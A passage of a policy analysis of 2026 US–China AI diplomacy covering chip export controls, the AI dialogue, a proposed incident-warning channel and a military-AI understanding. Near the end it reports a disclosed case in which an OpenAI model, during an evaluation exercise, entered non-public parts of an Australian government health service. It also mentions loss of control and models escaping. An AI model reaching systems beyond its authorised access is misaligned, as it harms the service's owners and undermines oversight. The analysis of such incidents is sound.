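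Critics reply that controls drive China to make its own chips, which shortens the US lead in the long run. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese chips had taken over the home market by August. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang had warned in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, though he also had a commercial interest in selling chips there.

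China's treatment of the H200 fits this argument but does not prove it. Years of controls may have convinced Beijing never to depend on American chips again, or Beijing may have wanted its own industry all along, in which case Washington lost little by imposing the controls. Either way, Chinese buyers did not rush back when Washington relaxed the rules, so relaxing them further may not undo the effect critics fear. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind".

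Chinese self-reliance would also make a future safety agreement harder to check. Engineers could build a monitoring system into American chips, but it could not monitor a data centre that ran on Chinese chips.

Critics also claim that export controls make China suspicious of every safety proposal. Xiao's account of Chinese distrust supports this claim, although China accepted the incident channel while the controls were in force. The suspicion seems likely to do the most harm to proposals that require substantial trust, such as joint testing or a limit on new models.

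The case for export controls as a safety measure is incomplete. They probably slow China down, but little in current American policy ensures that anyone uses the time gained for safety.

### Safety talks in the hands of trade negotiators

Many of the same officials now handle AI safety, tariffs and chips. Bessent disclosed the American proposal for the incident channel, he speaks for the administration on trade with China, and his department wrote the November chip rule. The subjects also come up at the same summits. According to Ng, the meetings in May and September produced better communication about AI risks, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

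This has some advantages. Bessent has the president's attention, which a specialist in model testing would not, and progress on trade may improve the mood. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust.

Negotiators might use safety cooperation to win concessions on other issues. Chinese officials could offer to report AI incidents in return for looser chip rules, or American officials could threaten to suspend the AI talks unless China bought more farm goods. A dispute over tariffs could then close a channel that both countries needed in an emergency. Because the truce expires nine days before the comment period on the chip rule ends, American negotiators could also be tempted to offer a softer rule to save the truce.

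Washington may already have delayed an export control for diplomatic reasons. On the day the rule came out, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. If Trump was right, Chinese officials would learn that they can negotiate over controls Washington calls essential to national security, and American hawks would conclude that talking to China weakens those controls.

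### Accusations of copying and hacking

In the November rule, the bureau listed "algorithmic theft" and weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of Chinese access to computing power. American companies have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on answers from American ones.

The dispute makes safety exchanges harder because the companies that know most about testing advanced models also believe that Chinese competitors have stolen from them. Anthropic, which has made this accusation, has little reason to tell Chinese experts how it spots suspicious users. Doing so could help people in China fight crime, but it could also help the next group that tries to copy its models avoid detection.

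Accusations of hacking could affect the incident channel directly. Bessent did not say who was using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Many of these models are free to download, so the attacker could be a criminal in any country, whom Chinese officials might be glad to help stop. If the attacker worked for the Chinese government, those officials would deny it. An American official who sends a warning often won't know who the attacker is. If the warning also accuses China, the recipients will probably defend their government before they look for the fault. The two sides could agree to use the channel only to discuss what an AI system is doing and how to stop it, and leave blame to ordinary diplomacy.

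### Congress and the next president

Even if Trump and Xi kept safety separate from competition, Congress could link the two issues again. The House has passed a bill by Republican Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress will closely examine how the administration handles chips that end up in China.

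New laws would reduce one risk, since a president could not trade away an export control that Congress had made compulsory. But Congress could also impose a control a week after a summit, regardless of what the presidents had said there, and Chinese officials might not care much which branch was responsible.

American chip policy also changes between and within administrations. Biden's officials issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, a week before he left office. Four months later, Trump's officials said they would drop it, and they formally did so in the November rule. Meanwhile, they allowed sales of the H200 and then restricted remote access. Given these changes, Chinese officials would be unwise to give up much in exchange for an American promise about AI.

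An incident channel is less vulnerable to US politics than a joint limit would be. Congress has few ways to block it because it needs little money and probably no new law, and a later president would also want to hear about a runaway Chinese model. But if no law requires the channel, little would stop a president from neglecting it.

### What could protect a carve-out

The administration could give the AI talks to people who don't negotiate tariffs or write chip rules. This would not reduce the American lead in models or markets, but the administration would lose some leverage because it could no longer offer concessions on AI in return for concessions on trade. CAISI's testers are obvious candidates, but they work for the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so Beijing might not see them as separate. China would have to send technical experts as well, or the talks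 could achieve as little as those in Geneva did in 2024. No senior American official appears to be pushing for this, and the Treasury's part in the November rule suggests the administration is not moving toward separation. A more realistic version would leave Bessent in charge but have a technical group meet on fixed dates, whatever happened to the trade truce.

Washington and Beijing could agree on a list of excluded subjects, such as the one in MacCarthy and Schonander's carve-out, which includes chip controls. Adopting that list would do little harm to the US goal of AI dominance, since Washington does not want to bargain over chips. Bessent has come closest to supporting the idea. After Shenzhen he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", although in the same interview he presented the American lead as a safety measure.

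China has less reason to agree to the separation, because it would lose a place to complain about chips. In return, Washington could promise not to cite anything Chinese experts disclosed in the talks as grounds for a new export control. Beijing could check whether each new rule cited a Chinese incident report, though it could not tell whether the disclosures had influenced American officials. The promise would occasionally deprive officials of their best evidence for denying China chips, so the Commerce Department would probably resist it.

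**Advance notice of new controls.** A month's notice of the November rule could have let Chinese companies stock up on a great deal of computing power. A few hours' notice would have done almost no harm, since the text was public for three days before it took effect. Washington could also avoid announcing controls in the week before a summit or an AI meeting, as Xiao has asked. Each delay would give China a few more days of access, and officials could make an exception for emergencies. The larger obstacle is political, because Lutnick came under pressure for supposedly acting too late, and few officials will now want to defend a delay for China's benefit.

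**A stated purpose and limits for each control.** The bureau did part of this in November by setting a threshold and exempting recommender systems. It could also say which danger each control addresses, which users it is meant to stop and what would lead officials to lift it. This would set back the dominance goal more than any of the other remedies. A control aimed only at weapons would have to allow exports to civilian companies with good safeguards, and some of them would train models that compete with American ones. China could also meet the conditions for lifting the control. An administration that wants to deny China the means to compete would not want to give it that chance, and nobody in power seems to be proposing this remedy.

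Washington could instead admit that some controls are for competition and stop defending those as protection against catastrophe. It would keep every chip restriction it has now, and Chinese experts would have less reason to fear that talking about a dangerous model would lead to more chip restrictions on their country. But Washington would find it harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales for the sake of an American lead than for the sake of stopping weapons of mass destruction.

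## What the US–China AI talks of 2026 show

American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI for six months when the new chip rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, for the third time that year, and by American accounts all three meetings produced some result on AI. The results themselves are less clear, because each government described them in its own words and sometimes left out what the other had announced.

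### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. It was meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, gave a vaguer account on 19 May. He said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In those remarks he talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol, terrorists or safety. An agenda that wide would let Chinese officials bring up chips, whereas a protocol on terrorists would not.

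After the presidents met again in September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed a dialogue and an incident channel among the results, but not the protocol. Officials may have made it part of the dialogue. If they abandoned it, they gave up the year's most specific proposal, which covered biological weapons, a danger comparatively easy to separate from US–China competition.

Early reactions to the May summit were cautious. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Specialists in a forum at DigiChina, a Stanford University project, were uncertain how promising the new channels were.

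The first meeting took four months to arrange. Asia Times (2026) said that Reuters had reported the plan on 21 July. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, along with the risks of advanced models. That would have brought the dispute over copied models into the safety talks. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had said China was talking because America was ahead. People in both countries could therefore tell their own public that the other side needed the talks more.

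Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned meeting as the first official talks solely on AI since Trump returned to office, with Bessent leading the American side. Days later, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, saw this as part of a hardening of American rhetoric before the summit. The Chinese delegation still came, presumably because it had learned to expect such speeches.

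The officials met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks were less focused on AI than Chen's sources had suggested. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed them within consultations on economic and trade issues. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) already described a regular dialogue as the next aim.

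Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The White House had used nearly the same words about the Geneva talks in 2024, but the talks then lapsed for two years. This time the presidents took up the matter within a week.

### One agreement in two versions

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. American officials disclosed the plan for an incident line before the two presidents met. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the visit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own text on Saturday. Neither text is a treaty or a joint statement.

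*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements. The White House said the two countries had "established" a dialogue, while the State Council said they had agreed on establishing one. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American promise. Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, so they apparently count New York as the first. They used almost identical wording about the incident channel, and said only that they had agreed to set it up.

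The difference that drew attention was over what to call the technology. According to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The State Council wrote "AI" throughout its version the next day, and Xinhua was still writing "AI" in November. Either China has not carried out the only part of the agreement that the public can easily check, or Xi never agreed to it. He may have just been polite about a word his host had invented, and the White House may have reported that as agreement.

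If that happened with a word, it could happen with a promise about weapons. The name could also cause confusion. The two texts cover the same things as long as "SI" means all AI, but an American official might one day read it as meaning only the most advanced models. A fault in an ordinary AI system that ran part of a power grid would then count as an "AI incident" in Beijing but have no special status in Washington.

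China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. After an accident between two uncrewed ships, this memorandum might matter more than the incident channel, because naval officers would have to calm the situation.

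### What "exactly where it is" allows

Trump agreed to the incident channel even though he wrote on 24 September, during the state visit, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Earlier that month he had also told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported.

Approving a warning line required little of Trump because the line does not regulate anything. No American company has to test a model for longer, hold one back or ask permission because of it, so he could approve it and still want no change in how companies build AI.

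The channel probably needs some change in the rules to work, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company has kept to itself. Under the current rules, the channel depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Some may be willing to share. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and newly discovered weaknesses. But a company might hesitate to report its worst accident if it knew the report would reach China.

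The two governments also missed a larger opportunity at the summit. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in his company's AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was slowing down too. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Without imposing anything on American industry, Trump could have asked Xi to get Chinese companies to match the slowdown that American companies had begun themselves. A Chinese refusal would have been informative. The lines on AI that the two governments published cover risks, benefits and incidents, but not the pace of development. Given Trump's post, he is unlikely to have raised it.

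### The exchange promised for November

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary did not list these subjects, so the Chinese may have had a different agenda.

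He also spoke about the incident channel. Newsroom America's summary of the Treasury's text, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), lists the channel among the things the two sides still expected to establish, so it was apparently not yet operating nearly seven weeks after the presidents agreed on it.

Bessent did specify that each nation would alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Reporting your own accident is embarrassing, so this channel would demand more of both governments than one for sharing news about terrorists. But it would leave gaps. If American investigators found a criminal in a third country using a French model to attack Chinese hospitals, the arrangement Bessent described would not require them to tell Beijing, although they might choose to.

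By 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place.

There are several innocent explanations. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Specialists may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been delayed a few weeks because the same officials were busy with tariffs. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after he returned from Shenzhen covers military AI, chips and trade, but not the exchange.

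The less innocent explanation is that the chip rule of 16 November delayed or prevented the specialists' meeting. Nobody has reported this, but the governments' silence about the meeting is weak evidence for it, because both publicised the September talks promptly. Whether the specialists met matters because one round of talks also took place in 2024. A second round, held on time in a month when the two governments were quarrelling about chips, would set 2026 apart.

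### The understanding on military AI

If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that this agreement was among the main achievements of the trip.

He described the agreement in ways that promise different things. First he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose an officer orders an attack by a hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. This satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first because the drones made military decisions with no human involved. Most of the dispute about AI in war concerns cases like this one.

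China's official account does not mention such an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributed this to Xi alone and did not mention armies. It did report another agreement from the same meeting, to draw up an action plan for what both governments now call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, so it did not leave out agreements as a rule.

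A readout is not a full record, and Chinese officials may confirm the military understanding elsewhere or may have preferred not to publicise it. The simplest explanation is probably that Xi repeated his usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and the Americans took it to cover the military, which it reasonably could. In that case, the two presidents agreed on wording, but what it forbids has not been settled.

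The history of the nuclear statement supports this reading. By Sullivan's account, American diplomats needed more than a year to get China to accept a single promise about nuclear launches. Bessent describes a much wider promise that covers conventional war, where both militaries are using AI. If Chinese leaders had accepted that in one meeting, their position would have changed very quickly. A loose understanding is more plausible and would explain why Xinhua reported nothing specific.

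Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition". That is a fair description of a promise to keep humans involved in starting a war, since neither government wants a machine to start one. It would be much less accurate for a broader promise that also covered targeting, where armies compete over speed.

Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He evidently does not consider the understanding on military AI to be regulation.

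### What each step cost and whom it binds

| Step | What it costs Washington | Could Beijing tell whether Washington kept it? | Would it bind the next president? | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on misuse, May | Nothing so far | There is no public text to check | No | Its contents, and whether it is still planned |
| AI dialogue, September | Officials' time and some criticism at home | Yes, since meetings happen or they don't | No | Who attends and how often |
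| Incident channel, September | Little until the first American accident, then embarrassment | Only if news of a hidden accident gets out | No | Who staffs it, what triggers a warning, what follows one |
| Memorandum on military crises, September | Little | Yes, the first time an officer calls | Not by itself | Whether it covers AI systems |
| Exchange of testing methods, proposed for November | Some knowledge of American capabilities | Partly, since experts can judge what they hear | No | Which tests and which models |
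| Human involvement in military operations, November | Nothing on the narrow reading, some speed on the wide one | No | No | What "major" and "involved" mean, and whether China agrees |

Exchanging testing methods is the only step that clearly requires giving up some competitive advantage, and neither government has reported doing it. Washington sacrificed little in the steps it is known to have taken, so Beijing has learned little from them about American motives.

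None of these steps would bind Trump's successor. Congress has not approved any of them, and the next president could end the dialogue by not scheduling a meeting. Biden and Xi's talks ended in much the same way. Officials could make an arrangement harder to abandon by giving it a permanent staff on each side, a calendar of meetings or a shared list of definitions. As of early December, the governments have not made any such measures public. Career officials who had used the channel for two years could also explain to a new president why it was worth keeping.

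### What would set off a warning

OpenAI has disclosed a case that shows how much the governments still have to decide. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients.

If the same thing happened to a Chinese health service, it is unclear whether the Americans would have to send a warning. An American model entering a foreign government's computers without permission sounds serious, but the incident might be too small to mention because the model would have done no known harm and stopped when the exercise ended. American officials would be tempted to say nothing. If Chinese officials later found traces of an intrusion from an American company's computers, they might well conclude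 that American spies were behind it.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this confusion. He argues that the US and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one. The Cold War arrangements he cites as examples had an advantage because the US and Soviet governments both knew what a missile launch was.

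*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel in more detail than anything the governments have published. The channel would carry technical information about dangers both countries share, including malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by terrorists or criminals, theft of a model by a third party, and accidental cross-border effects. Diplomats would handle clear attacks by one government on the other outside this channel. Sending a warning would be voluntary and create no enforceable commitments.

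Because the channel is voluntary, it is easy to accept but also easy to neglect. It would not have required anyone to report the imagined intrusion into a Chinese health service. The proposal tries to compensate by having officials use the line regularly for routine exchanges, so that they know one another before an emergency. This is sensible, because the hard part of such a warning is persuading the recipient that it is honest, and a stranger would struggle to convince Chinese officials that an American model had got loose in their country's computers by accident.

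Staffing matters for the same reason. Bessent leads the American side of the talks, but a finance official would be poorly placed to judge in the middle of the night whether a model had really escaped. The governments also haven't said what the recipient of a message should do. At a minimum, the sender should stay available to answer technical questions, and both sides should avoid retaliating while they establish the facts. A line that carries only the first message could make matters worse, because the recipient would know something was wrong but have no way to find out more.

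### Three ways to read the talks

Optimists can argue that the events of 2026 already show a carve-out can exist alongside a race. Between July and November, the United States kept issuing threats and restrictions aimed at Chinese AI. China protested each time, but its officials still went to New York and Washington and received Trump in Shenzhen. Practical cooperation existed alongside competition for several months, as Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, had argued in early September that it should.

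This is real evidence, and better than anything from 2024. But over the same months the two governments wanted to preserve a trade truce and cut tariffs, and China had agreed to buy American soybeans and coal. The AI talks may have survived because they were tied to a trade relationship that both presidents wanted to protect, in which case they were never separate from the wider relationship. If the truce collapsed in January and specialists kept meeting about AI, the optimists would have a much stronger case.

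Sceptics see the talks as empty gestures that carry little political risk for either president. On this view, the talks let Trump look like a peacemaker and Xi like a responsible leader, while companies in both countries carry on as before. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but are also committed to using AI to compete globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts quoted in the same article expected modest steps at most.

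So far the record best fits the sceptics' view. A protocol has vanished, a channel has no public rules, and the larger country's president wants nothing to change. The sceptics are less convincing when they infer that the results are worthless, because each government has selfish reasons to use an incident channel, whatever it thinks of the other.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, hold a third view, stated in the title of their article, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, made a similar point about the September summit as a whole. He thought its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the current stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would rest on more than the two presidents' personal relationship.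 On this view, what officials discuss in the first few meetings hardly matters, because the benefit comes years later, when there is a crisis and they know whom to call.

This argument is hard to test. Suppose serious incidents that threaten both countries happen once every two years on average. Even a channel that worked perfectly would then carry no warnings in its first six months nearly four times out of five. An unstaffed channel would also carry none, so waiting will be a very weak test of which kind the two governments have built.

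Officials would find out much sooner by running drills. They could send each other a practice warning every month and record how long the other side took to reply and whether a technical expert was available. Neither country would give away anything important, and a government that ignored the practice warnings would show that it was not serious. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. These exchanges could use the same line.

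Talks must also be repeated to become a habit. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular meetings, as do Godek and Elmgren. AI talks below the level of the presidents have begun but could easily lapse. Since May, the two governments have publicly confirmed one round, which economic officials held during trade consultations.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably discuss the tariff cuts and the fate of the truce, so AI may not get much time. Even a short discussion could be enough for them to publish a date for the next round of AI talks and name the office on each side that will answer an incident warning. That would be better evidence that the channel exists than another statement about human control.
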